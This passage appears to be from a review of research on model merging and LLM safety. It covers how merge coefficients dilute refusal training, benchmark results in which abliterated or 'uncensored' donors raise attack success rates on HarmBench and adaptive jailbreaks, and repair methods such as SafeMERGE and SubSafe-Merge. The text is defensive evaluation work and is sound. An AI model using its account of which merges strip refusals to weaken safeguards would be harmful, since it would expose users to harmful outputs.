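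### Searching for coefficients with domain data alone

Hammoud and colleagues built on two methods that choose merge coefficients automatically. EvoMM uses an evolutionary search:

1. Sample several sets of coefficients at random.
2. Build a merged model from each set, using a method such as TIES.
3. Score every merged model on a chosen criterion, such as accuracy on biomedical questions.
4. Sample new sets close to the best one, and repeat until the scores stop improving.

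LM-Cocktail skips the repeated search. It measures each parent's average loss on a few example questions and answers, and calculates

λ_t = exp(−loss_t) / Σ_s exp(−loss_s).

These coefficients multiply the parents' full weights and always add up to 1, so raising the specialist's coefficient lowers the aligned parent's by the same amount. In a made-up example, the specialist has a loss of 1 on medical questions and the aligned parent has a loss of 2, which gives the aligned parent a coefficient of 0.27. If the specialist came from the raw model, the merged model keeps only 27% of the safety update, a share set by the medical losses rather than by any decision about safety.

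In the paper, choosing coefficients for domain skill alone produced a merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH2 that gave safe answers to only 61.6% of the unsafe prompts, below both parents and 11.1 points below the TIES merge. A merge of three models fell to 49.1%. This tuning, which most people would regard as good practice, made the models less safe because the selection criterion did not reward refusals.

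The way the researchers generate domain data could make this worse. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them, and its answers become the targets. The specialist is the model most likely to reproduce those answers, so a search that minimises the loss on them is biased towards λ = 1, where nothing remains of τ_align. Questions with independently verified answers would probably bias the search less, since the aligned parent also gets some of those right.

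Dilution can explain most of the fall but not why the merged model ended up below both parents. If less of the safety update simply means fewer refusals, any λ between 0 and 1 should put the merged model somewhere between its parents. The gap below MAmmoTH2 is only 3.2 points, or about 55 prompts. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the gap, so it is on the edge of what chance could produce. (All the models answered the same prompts, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.)

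If the gap is real, it has at least two possible explanations. First, a search that allows coefficients above 1 could make the aligned parent's share negative. With λ = 1.2, for example, the merged model contains −0.2τ_align, which moves it away from safety training. Second, a model can be judged "safe" because it is incompetent. A maths specialist might answer a harmful request with something irrelevant, and a little of Mistral's chat training could make it better at following instructions before making it better at refusing. Comparing the merged model's answers with MAmmoTH2's would help to distinguish these explanations.

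Whatever the cause, I think the 30-point gap between the merged model and Mistral matters more than the merged model scoring below both parents. The search produced a model about as unsafe as the specialist, so nearly all of the safety that Mistral could have contributed was lost.

### Adding refusals to the search

Hammoud and colleagues' remedy is to treat safety as another task that the coefficients have to serve. They create the safety data in four steps:

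1. An uncensored model writes unsafe questions, since an aligned one might refuse to write them.
2. Every parent in the merge answers each question.
3. Llama Guard 2 identifies which answers are refusals.
4. For each question, one refusal, chosen at random, becomes the target answer. Questions that no parent refused drop out.

The evolutionary search then looks for the coefficients that minimise

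L = L_safety + αL_expert,

where each term is the merged model's average cross-entropy loss on one of the two datasets. Cross-entropy is low when the model gives a high probability to the target answer. L_safety is therefore low when the merged model is likely to refuse unsafe questions, and L_expert is low when it is likely to answer domain questions as the specialists did. The number α sets the balance between the two. As α grows, the search approaches the one that had ignored safety.

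The effect on the percentage of safe answers was large:

| Merge | Search with domain data only | Search with safety data added |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and MAmmoTH2 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Three models | 49.1 | 76.6 |

Much of the 16.5-point improvement in the first row reverses damage from the domain-only search. TIES had already reached 72.7% without safety data, so the gain over that merge is only 5.4 points. The merged model still gave unsafe answers to 21.9% of the prompts, more than two and a half times Mistral's 8.5%, which is a substantial loss for someone who already has Mistral and cares about refusals.

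The researchers report that the extra safety didn't reduce domain accuracy. This may be because many combinations of coefficients do almost equally well on maths questions. A search that measures only maths doesn't favour the safer combinations, but one that also uses safety data can. When maths and refusal need different coefficients, the search can only find a compromise. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a short round of training might repair some of the remaining loss, and later repair methods adjust individual layers instead of whole models.

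The method needs at least one parent that refuses harmful questions, because questions that no parent refuses drop out of the safety data. Merging two specialists that both came from raw models would leave almost no safety data for the search. Each new merge also needs its own search, since the right coefficients depend on the parents, and every round of the evolutionary version builds and tests a batch of merged models. This still takes much less compute than retraining, and synthetic data spares developers from collecting their own. But the search gives up some of the convenience that makes merging attractive, and people who download two models and average them are unlikely to run it.

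The paper's OpenBioLLM case is a medical merge. In 2026, Song and Zheng still described transferring clinical expertise without compromising safety guardrails as an unsolved problem.

### What a safe-answer score leaves out

The search uses Llama Guard 2 to select the refusals that the merged model should imitate, and the final test uses it again to judge whether the merged model's answers are safe. If Llama Guard 2 wrongly accepts a certain kind of evasive but harmful answer, such answers can become targets in the search and then pass the test. A second judge from a different developer, or human review of a sample of answers, would make the reported gains more convincing.

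The score also can't measure unnecessary refusals, and the search has a similar weakness. It uses unsafe questions as safety data and ordinary questions as domain data, so neither set is designed to include harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how much paracetamol is toxic to a child, though a biomedical model has to answer many of these.

A binary verdict can also miss smaller changes. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes models merged by simple methods whose answers stayed under a toxicity classifier's threshold but, by the paper's other diagnostics, moved away from those of the safety-trained parent. Two models with the same percentage of safe answers could therefore differ in how close their answers come to being harmful. The 1,733 prompts are also a static test, and a diluted safety update might do worse on an adaptive one.

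## 120 merges compared: when an added skill lowers safety

Hammoud and colleagues had only two pairs of parent models, so they couldn't separate the effect of the specialist from that of the chat model or the merging method. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) varied all three in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They built 120 merged models and measured how often each one answered harmful requests, using their SkillSafe-Bench tests.

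### One base and one donor at a time

Each merge combined an aligned chat model with one donor, the fine-tuned model that supplies the task vector. The three bases were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. For each base there were two donors:

- The maths donor was a LoRA adapter that the researchers trained for one pass over a set of maths questions and answers.
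- The refusal-removed donor was a public abliterated model, one edited to stop refusing.

The researchers merged each of three bases with each of two donors, using four methods (linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES) and five merge coefficients (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), for a total of 120 merges.

Both donors started from the aligned model, so their task vectors don't subtract its safety training, unlike the task vector of a specialist built on a raw model. Any loss of refusal must come from changes made by the donor's own training or editing.

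The static test used 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection covering topics such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright. Two classifiers, HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3, classified every answer, and an answer counted as harmful only if both flagged it. To check this rule, the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, and the rule matched their labels on 84. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. HarmBench's classifier did better alone (0.78), while Llama Guard 3 alone reached only 0.42 because it flagged too many answers. Errors on this scale could distort a difference of a few points between two models, but could hardly distort one of 40 points.

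### Static results: the donor and the base both matter

The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over the four merging methods.

| Base (rate before merging) | Donor | λ = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (20) | Maths | 17 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen (20) | Refusal-removed | 26 | 33 | 47 | 58 | 61 |
| Llama (17) | Maths | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama (17) | Refusal-removed | 19 | 24 | 30 | 39 | 54 |
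| Mistral (48) | Maths | 51 | 61 | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| Mistral (48) | Refusal-removed | 51 | 57 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

On Qwen and Llama, the refusal-removed donor raised the attack success rate more when it made up more of the merge. At a coefficient of 0.2, the increase was only 6 points on Qwen and 2 on Llama. Tests of ability did not reveal the loss of safety. With task arithmetic and a coefficient of 0.6, the Qwen merge's attack success rate rose from 20% to 46%, but it still scored 74% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same as its base. Its maths score on GSM8K held steady at 80%.

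Merging with the maths donor lowered the measured rates for Qwen and Llama to as little as 9% and 7%, but Ma and colleagues attribute this largely to a judging artefact. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Its official check looks for verbatim copying, whereas the two classifiers judged whether an answer looked harmful. In a smaller sample of 50 requests, the classifiers flagged 21% of the answers that the base models and their maths merges gave to copyright requests, while the official check flagged none. Most of the apparent improvement comes from such answers, so the maths merges are probably about as safe as their bases on these requests.

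Even "about as safe" is better than earlier studies would suggest. Farn and colleagues saw harmless fine-tuning weaken refusal in the same Qwen model, and *RefusalGuard* reports the same for the Llama model. SkillSafe-Bench shows that a maths skill can leave refusal roughly intact, but it used one maths dataset and one training recipe, so other maths adapters may behave differently.

On Mistral, both donors raised the attack success rate, and for most coefficients the maths adapter raised it slightly more than the refusal-removed donor did. Ma and colleagues suggest that a strongly aligned base stays safe when merged with a harmless donor, but that almost any merge makes a weakly aligned base less safe. Mistral is the only weakly aligned base in the study, so the cause could instead be something else about the model. But an earlier version of Mistral also lost safety easily in the merge with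 MAmmoTH2.

### Why the four methods agree

For any given base, donor and coefficient, the four methods gave attack success rates within 3.5 points of each other. Changing the donor or the base had a far larger effect. At a coefficient of 1, Qwen's rate was 11% with the maths donor and 61% with the refusal-removed one. With the maths donor at the same coefficient, the rate was 8% for Llama and 65% for Mistral. TIES and DARE-TIES gave results close to those of the other methods, so neither appears to protect or damage refusal in particular. The differences in attack success probably come from the donor's weight changes and the base's response to them.

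The design of the experiment made this agreement likely, however. With one donor, linear averaging and task arithmetic are the same calculation:

(1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_donor = θ_base + λ(θ_donor − θ_base) = θ_base + λτ

The measured rates for these two methods still differ by up to 2.6 points, so small numerical differences could account for much of the 3.5-point spread. TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve, and DARE-TIES leaves the expected change the same. When λ is 1, task arithmetic returns the donor, so the last column of the table largely describes the donors.

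The 120 merges therefore show the effect of adding increasing amounts of one fine-tuning change to a base. They don't test interference between several donors, where the choice of method can matter a lot, as it did in the equal-data rerun of the Gemma experiment.

### Harmless donors and "uncensored" ones

A few other merges with Qwen used different donors. A coding adapter gave an attack success rate of 24%, compared with 20% for the base, a difference that chance could easily produce with 400 requests. An adapter trained on Alpaca, the general instruction data that Qi and colleagues also used, raised the rate to 28%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

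The difference may be because maths and coding data teach a model to answer particular kinds of question, whereas a broad set of instructions teaches it to do whatever the user asks. If so, the breadth of the donor's training data may matter as much as whether it contains anything harmful. The comparison included only one adapter of each kind, which is too few to establish this.

Labels are also a poor guide to how dangerous a donor is. Six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct described as uncensored or abliterated had attack success rates from 21% to 68% before any merging. The researchers merged four of them into Qwen by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6:

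| Donor | Rate before merging (%) | Rate after merging (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main refusal-removed donor | 61 | 46 |
| Model fine-tuned not to refuse | 63 | 47 |
| Second abliterated model, later version | 68 | 62 |
| Second abliterated model, earlier version | 21 | no erosion reported |

Less safe donors produced less safe merges. Two versions of an abliterated model from the same developer fall at opposite ends of the range, so testing a donor is much more informative than reading its description. (The paper proposes a way to recognise some of these donors from their weights alone, and a repair called SubSafe-Merge.) But Song and Zheng warn that merged models can behave unsafely in ways their parents don't, so parents that each pass safety checks can still merge into an unsafe model.

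### Adaptive tests

Ma and colleagues also ran adaptive tests on a random sample of 50 of the 400 requests. The next table compares attack success rates, in percent, for the two kinds of test on those 50 requests, using merges made by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6.

| Model | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen with maths | 10 | 28 |
| Qwen with refusal-removed donor | 52 | 54 |
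| Llama base | 20 | 22 |
| Llama with maths | 6 | 12 |
| Llama with refusal-removed donor | 30 | 34 |
| Mistral base | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral with maths | 64 | 54 |
| Mistral with refusal-removed donor | 58 | 68 |

The paper reports that adaptive rates exceeded static ones by an average of about 20 points on Qwen, 3 on Llama and 1 on Mistral. Recalculating these averages from the published rates shows that the Qwen and Llama figures cover only the base and its three maths merges, while the Mistral figure also includes three merges with the refusal-removed donor. Across all seven models for each base, the gaps are 12, 2 and 1 points. For the base and maths merges alone, they are 20, 3 and −2. Qwen has by far the largest gap either way, but its 20-point average covers only the models that looked fairly safe in the static test.

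Much of this fragility was there before merging. Unmerged Qwen went from 24% on the static test to 48% under adaptive attack, a rise at least as large as for any Qwen merge. The maths merges of Qwen had adaptive rates of 28% to 38%, below the base model's rate, though the judging artefact probably explains part of that too. The maths merges therefore inherited a weakness that the static test had missed, rather than making Qwen easier to attack.

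One way to picture the difference between Qwen and Llama is to give each request a margin, which is how strongly the model favours refusing over answering. The model refuses when the margin is positive, and a merge shifts the margin, to first order, in proportion to λ. A static test counts the positive margins but doesn't measure their size, whereas an adaptive attack lowers the margins. Qwen and Llama could therefore refuse about equally often in the static test even if Qwen's margins were much smaller. Smaller margins would also help explain why the refusal-removed donor damaged Qwen sooner than Llama as its coefficient rose.

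Mistral fits this pattern less well, because a maths adapter overcame many of its refusals but the adaptive test didn't. The adaptive test may have been weak on Mistral, since it found fewer harmful answers than the static test for three of the six Mistral merges.

### How far the adaptive results generalise

Rates based on fifty requests are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen's maths merge at a coefficient of 0.6 runs from 17% to 42%, and Llama's runs from 6% to 24%, so the two overlap. The result is firmer when the Qwen maths merges at three coefficients are pooled. The adaptive rate is then 17 points above the static rate, with an interval of 9 to 25 points. Without the copyright requests, the gap grows to 25 points. For Llama, every reported interval for the gap included zero.

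A second, different kind of adaptive test separated the two bases more clearly. It succeeded on 66–76% of requests to Qwen's maths merges and 22–24% of requests to Llama's. Unmerged Qwen had a rate of 76%, which again suggests that the weakness came from the base. The researchers used this second test to extend the comparison to three more bases, with a maths coefficient of 0.6:

| Base | Static, before merging | Adaptive, before merging | Static, with maths | Adaptive, with maths |
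|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |

Gemma had the lowest static rate of all six bases, but it gave harmful answers to most requests under the adaptive test, both before and after merging. Merging may have made the larger Qwen model less safe under this test, since its adaptive rate rose from 54% to 70%, but that is a difference of eight requests and could be chance.

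Which base model looks fragile also depends on the test. In the first adaptive test, Gemma and its maths merge had rates of 0% and 4%, while Phi-4-mini and its merge had 28% and 32%, the opposite order. Ma and colleagues argue that the first test worked poorly on Gemma, and the second test's results support this. But a low adaptive rate can also mean only that a particular attack failed. All of these rates are lower bounds on what a more capable attacker could achieve.

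The researchers also changed their main claim after seeing the results, and they say so in the paper. They had planned to report a general gap between static and adaptive rates only if it averaged more than 15 points and its confidence interval excluded 10. The gap was large on some bases and absent on others, so they instead reported that static safety doesn't predict adaptive robustness. They also disclose that an earlier sample, which took the first requests on the list instead of a random selection, had inflated the gap to about 25 points.

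The revised claim is reasonable for models with low static rates, as Gemma and Llama show. It is too strong for static tests in general, because a high static rate is direct evidence that a model gives harmful answers. The researchers settled on the claim after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new base models with the attacks and analysis fixed beforehand.

### A language merge that kept most of its safety scores

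Merging can also restore safety characteristics that a specialist lacks. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, wanted to improve Google's Gemma 3 in languages with little online text, such as Chichewa, which people speak in Malawi, and Māori. They started from the raw pretrained model, trained it further on text in English and the new language, and then fine-tuned it on instructions in both. The resulting language expert had never received Gemma's chat and safety training, so they merged it with the official chat model:

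θ_merged = θ_raw + (1 − λ)τ_chat + λτ_expert

For Chichewa they chose λ = 0.6 because it gave the best combined score on Chichewa and English tests, without considering safety. At this value, the merge contains only 40% of the change that turned raw Gemma into a chat model, so its safety should drop substantially if the dilution argument holds.

The table shows results on three English tests. BBQ measures social bias, while ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts concern toxicity. Higher scores are better except on RealToxicityPrompts, where lower scores are better.

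| Model | BBQ | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 chat model, 4B | 59.3 | 81.5 | 0.35 |
| Chichewa expert, 4B | 48.7 | 42.5 | 4.79 |
| Merged, 4B | 54.3 | 77.6 | 1.44 |
| Gemma 3 chat model, 12B | 67.4 | 86.2 | 0.21 |
| Chichewa expert, 12B | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
| Merged, 12B | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

The merged models scored much closer to the original chat models than to the language experts, and the Māori merges showed the same pattern. But the RealToxicityPrompts score, though still low, was about four times the original at both sizes, and the smaller Chichewa merge lost five points on BBQ. That merge also fell from 68.9% to 55.5% on a coding test, while the 12B merge lost hardly any coding ability.

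These results seem surprising compared with those of *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which blended the 12B Gemma 3 chat model with its raw version. With 40% of the chat model's weights, that blend scored 43.3 on ToxiGen, while the Chichewa merge scored 86.5 with the same share. Even with 90%, the blend scored 58.2. The unmerged chat model scored nearly the same in both studies (86.4 and 86.2), so differences in how they ran the test probably don't explain the contrast.

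The two 12B models differ mainly in the formula's 0.6τ_expert term, which the blend with raw Gemma lacks. The expert had its own instruction training, and the researchers had removed toxic material from its training text. Its weight changes may therefore have shifted the model in some of the same directions as Gemma's chat training and made up for the missing 60%. The blend's scores stayed at about 43 until the chat model's share passed one half, which suggests a threshold where a modest extra shift could make a large difference. Merging the chat model with a language expert that had no instruction training would test this explanation.

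None of the three tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the results can't be compared directly with the attack success rates from SkillSafe-Bench. Zamir and colleagues also tested bias and toxicity only in English, although the models are meant for people who speak Chichewa and Māori. They warn that merging on its own is unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

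## Restoring safety by merging

The Chichewa merge recovered most of its bias and toxicity scores by accident, but other researchers use the same arithmetic to repair models that refuse too little. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change. Some change every weight in the same proportion, while others change only selected layers, selected weights, or a few directions within each layer.

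### Going part of the way back

The simplest repair needs only the aligned chat model and the copy fine-tuned from it. Farn and colleagues took a weighted average of the two:

θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_tuned = θ_aligned + λτ

The fine-tuning started from an aligned model, so a smaller λ reduces the changes from fine-tuning without weakening the safety update, unlike in the merge of Mistral with MAmmoTH2.

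The researchers tried values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that scored best on held-out task data. They used no safety data. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. Before fine-tuning, the aligned model's attack success rate was 0% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and 1.2% on HEx-PHI.

| Task | Task score: aligned | Fine-tuned | Merged | AdvBench (%): fine-tuned | Merged | HEx-PHI (%): fine-tuned | Merged |
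|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical dialogue | 52.4 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 71.6 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Tool use | 89.8 | 89.9 | 92.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Medical training damaged safety the most, and merging reversed nearly all of that damage. The merged model kept the whole gain in the medical score, though that score measures only how closely an answer resembles a real doctor's reply, not whether the advice is correct. Averaging also restored much of the general instruction-following ability that Llama had lost during fine-tuning.

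The repair was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After reasoning training, its attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 17.9%, and merging lowered it to 12.3%, compared with 9.1% for the aligned model. In some cases fine-tuning had not raised the attack success rate, so merging had no lost safety to restore. The Qwen coding model, for example, scored 8.0% on HEx-PHI in the paper's table, although the text states that fine-tuning raised the rate in every setting.

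Merging does better than it would if skill and refusal both changed in strict proportion to λ, in which case halving λ would recover half the lost refusals and lose half the new skill. A plausible reason is that both depend on thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aligned model's margin in favour of refusing a certain request is 3, and fine-tuning subtracts 4. The fine-tuned model answers the request, but at λ = 0.5 the margin is 1 and the model refuses. Now suppose that the margin in favour of the correct answer to a task question starts at −1, and fine-tuning adds 4. At λ = 0.5 this margin is also 1, so the model answers correctly. Averaging works well when fine-tuning has moved the task answers far past their threshold but the refusals only just past theirs. Chen and colleagues' noise tests, in which scores stayed level and then collapsed, are consistent with this explanation.

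Choosing λ by task score alone leaves safety partly to chance. On the medical task, the Llama merge made with SLERP still had a HEx-PHI rate of 24.3%, compared with 4.1% for the plain average. The two methods are nearly the same calculation for models this similar, so the most likely explanation is that the medical scores happened to be highest at a larger λ for SLERP. Including some refusals in the selection data, as Hammoud and colleagues did in their coefficient search, would reduce the risk of choosing an unsafe λ.

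### Adding alignment to a specialist that never had it

A specialist trained from a raw model has no aligned earlier version to go back to. Thakkar and colleagues instead borrow the alignment of a sibling, a chat model built from the same raw model. Their method, MergeAlign, adds both task vectors at full strength:

θ_merged = θ_raw + τ_domain + τ_align

They applied it to a medical and a financial specialist, both built on the base Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the sibling. They compared the merged medical model with the same specialist trained directly with ORPO, a method that uses ranked pairs of answers. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

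| Treatment of the medical specialist | Medical score | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO on a LoRA adapter | 59.75 | 81.46 |
| The same, with a different safety dataset | 60.29 | 86.13 |
| ORPO on all the weights | 58.58 | 89.55 |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 99.67 |

The comparison is slightly biased towards merging. The researchers ran ORPO on public datasets with few attempts at tuning, whereas the chat model already had Meta's own safety training, which was presumably far more extensive. But a developer with a medical model and a modest budget faces much the same choice, and reusing Meta's work looks like their better option.

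Merging the specialist and the chat model with SLERP gave safety scores about 10% lower than MergeAlign's. The paper suggests interference as the cause, because SLERP interpolates all the weights and not just the task vectors. Dilution is a simpler explanation, since a model halfway between the two contains only about half of τ_align, while MergeAlign keeps all of it.

The paper also notes that the merged model is about equally far from both parents and suggests that this may explain its good balance between knowledge and safety. By the merging formula, the merged model differs from the specialist by exactly τ_align and from the chat model by exactly τ_domain, so equal distances mean only that the two task vectors have about the same length. Similar lengths could still matter, given how badly some merges of unequal vectors turned out.

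With Qwen2.5 models, MergeAlign made a coding specialist safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a maths specialist worse at maths and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes. Randomly dropping half of each task vector's entries with DARE helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. This failure isn't surprising, because adding the vectors at full strength prevents dilution but not interference. MergeAlign also depends on having a well-aligned sibling model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was close to perfect on these prompts, and a less well-aligned chat model would improve safety less.

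### SafeMERGE: repairing only some layers

Both methods so far change every layer, including layers where fine-tuning may have added skill without harming refusal. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, try to find the layers responsible for the damage and repair only those. Their method starts from an aligned model fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, and it requires a second adapter, trained on harmful requests paired with safe answers. It then goes through the model layer by layer:

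1. Subtract the raw model's weights from the aligned model's: V = W_aligned − W_raw. The directions in which V changes the layer's output serve as an estimated safety subspace.
2. Take the layer's fine-tuning update ΔW and map it towards that subspace by calculating CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖.
3. Measure how much the mapping turned the update: ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW).
4. If ρ is below a threshold, replace the update with αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the same layer of the safety adapter.
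5. If ρ is at or above the threshold, leave the layer alone.

A higher threshold repairs more layers. The best thresholds were between 0.6 and 0.8, and the method changed the adapters in 28 to 34 layers of each model. Once the two adapters exist, the procedure runs on an ordinary CPU.

The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and separately on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The next table shows task accuracy and the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a fixed list of harmful requests, as percentages.

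| Model and task | Harmful: original | Fine-tuned | SafeMERGE | Accuracy: fine-tuned | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B, maths | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, biomedical | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
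| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 11.3 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B, biomedical | 18.2 | 26.0 | 8.5 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 14.2 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 78.8 | 79.5 |

With SafeMERGE, three of the four models gave fewer harmful answers than they had before fine-tuning. Moving back towards the original model couldn't achieve that alone, so part of the improvement must come from the safety training in the second adapter. The fairest comparison is therefore with mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and SafeMERGE did at least as well as that. On the maths-trained Qwen-2, for example, 13.7% of answers were harmful with mixing and 8.2% with SafeMERGE.

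Djuhera and colleagues also tested merging whole models, a method they attribute to Farn and colleagues. It reduced harm less than SafeMERGE did and lost more skill, especially on Qwen-2.5, where maths accuracy fell from 77.0% to 65.7%. Farn and colleagues had seen no such losses, and differences in λ or in the training could explain this. In the main SafeMERGE experiments, the repaired models kept their general knowledge and their ability to follow instructions, but the experiments did not test whether the models refuse harmless requests.

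The cosine in step 3 gives ΔW and −ΔW the same score, however many directions V has, because C reverses along with the update. Suppose that V has a single direction and that an update is written as two numbers, the first along that direction and the second at right angles to it. The update (0.6, 0.8) has ρ = 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would mark it for repair. The update (−1, 0) pushes the layer straight back along the direction of its safety training, yet it has ρ = 1 and passes as perfectly safe. The paper describes a low score as a sign that the update is at right angles or opposed to the safety direction, but the formula doesn't distinguish an opposed update from an aligned one.

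So SafeMERGE may work more because it adds a good safety adapter to some layers than because it finds the harmful ones. The choice of layers does have some effect, though. When the researchers chose layers by how far they had moved instead of by cosine similarity, the maths accuracy of Llama-3.1 fell to 42.1% and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful. Repairing the same number of randomly chosen layers would be the most direct test of how much the choice matters.

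### LED-Merging: giving safety and skill separate weights

Farn's method and SafeMERGE each repair a single fine-tuned model. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent the damage while merging a chat model with specialists. SkillSafe-Bench, whose first author is also named Ma, comes from a different group. "LED" stands for the method's three steps, "locate, elect and disjoint". All the parent models come from one raw model. The paper calls the units it selects neurons, although its formulas select individual weights.

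1. **Locate.** For each parent, and for the raw base, score every weight on example questions and answers from that parent's task: I = average of |θ × ∂L/∂θ|. This estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight were zero.
2. **Elect.** Keep the weights that rank near the top in both the parent and the base.
3. **Disjoint.** Drop every weight that two or more parents have elected.
4. **Merge.** Add each parent's changes to the raw base, but only at the weights that this parent still holds.

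If weights 1, 2 and 3 are selected from the chat model and weights 3 and 4 from the maths model, weight 3 returns to its raw value and both models' changes to it are lost. If both changes had survived trimming, TIES would have averaged them if they had the same sign and kept only the larger one if they didn't. Resetting the weights selected from both models could harm both safety and skills, because the researchers found substantial overlap between the weights that matter for safety and those that matter for maths or code, especially in the attention layers.

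The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench and accuracy on GSM8K, in percent. The Llama 3 merges also include a coding specialist.

| Model | Llama 3: harmful | Llama 3: maths | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat parent | 21.5 | 81.1 | 54.8 | 50.2 |
| Maths parent | 42.0 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 75.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 13.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
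| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 50.3 |

LED-Merging is clearly the best at reducing harmful answers, but it added almost no maths skill. The Mistral merge has the same maths accuracy as its chat parent. The Llama merge scores 52.4% in maths, 29 points below its chat parent, with about the same attack success rate, so anyone who cares about maths and safety would do better to keep the chat model. The paper claims that the method preserves 95% of utility and gives the 52.4% as an example, but that is 66% of the maths parent's accuracy. The coding results are better, with the Llama merge solving 44.6% of the MBPP programming problems, against 33.6% for the coding specialist.

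An experiment on Mistral shows that the disjoint step caused the loss in maths ability. Without the step, the merged model scored 72.9% on maths, nearly matching its maths parent, but gave harmful answers to 63.0% of requests. With it, the maths score fell to 50.3% and the rate of harmful answers to 16.0%. The method therefore mostly favoured safety over maths rather than resolving the conflict between them. It's also unclear why the merged Mistral model is so much safer than either parent. It may have kept the changes that cause refusal without those that make a chat model comply readily, or it may refuse too much in general. Testing it on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help to decide between these explanations, but the benchmarks include none.

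### SubSafe-Merge: removing the refusal directions from a donor

In SubSafe-Merge, Ma and colleagues of the SkillSafe-Bench study use a safety subspace in the opposite way from SafeMERGE. They subtract a public refusal-removed version of the chat model from the chat model itself. In each layer, the few strongest directions of that difference (eight in the main tests) form the subspace S. The overlap of a donor's task vector with S is the share of its squared length that lies inside:

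overlap = ‖P_S τ‖² / ‖τ‖²

Here P_S keeps the part of a change that lies in S, and P_⊥ keeps the rest. SubSafe-Merge adds only the rest:

θ_merged = θ_aligned + Σ λ_i P_⊥ f(τ_i)

If S has a single direction, the update (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example has an overlap of 0.36 and becomes (0, 0.8). The update (−1, 0) has an overlap of 1 and disappears. SafeMERGE would repair the first update and accept the second.

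Adapters for maths, code, medicine, finance and law all had overlaps of about 0.001, while the main donor with refusal removed had an overlap of 0.99. The low values are roughly what chance would produce, since eight directions in a layer with 4,000 output directions capture 0.2% of a random update on average. The high value is partly a result of the method, because the researchers derived S from a model with the same kind of edit.

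They merged this donor into three chat models by task arithmetic with λ = 0.6. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the study's static test and its first adaptive test.

| Base | Static: base | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | Adaptive: base | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20 | 46 | 18 | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama | 17 | 31 | 18 | 22 | 34 | 16 |
| Mistral | 48 | 59 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 66 |

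On Qwen, the static rate returned to the base model's level and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 80%. Just reducing the donor's contribution to λ = 0.2 had left the static rate at about 26%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because this donor had no new skill to preserve. With an overlap of 0.99, the projection removes all but about 8% of the task vector's length, so the merged model is very nearly the original Qwen and therefore keeps its refusals and maths ability. A harder test would use a donor that has learned a useful skill and also lost refusals.

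The method also misses other ways of losing safety. The table below shows how static rates changed when the researchers merged other donors into Qwen.

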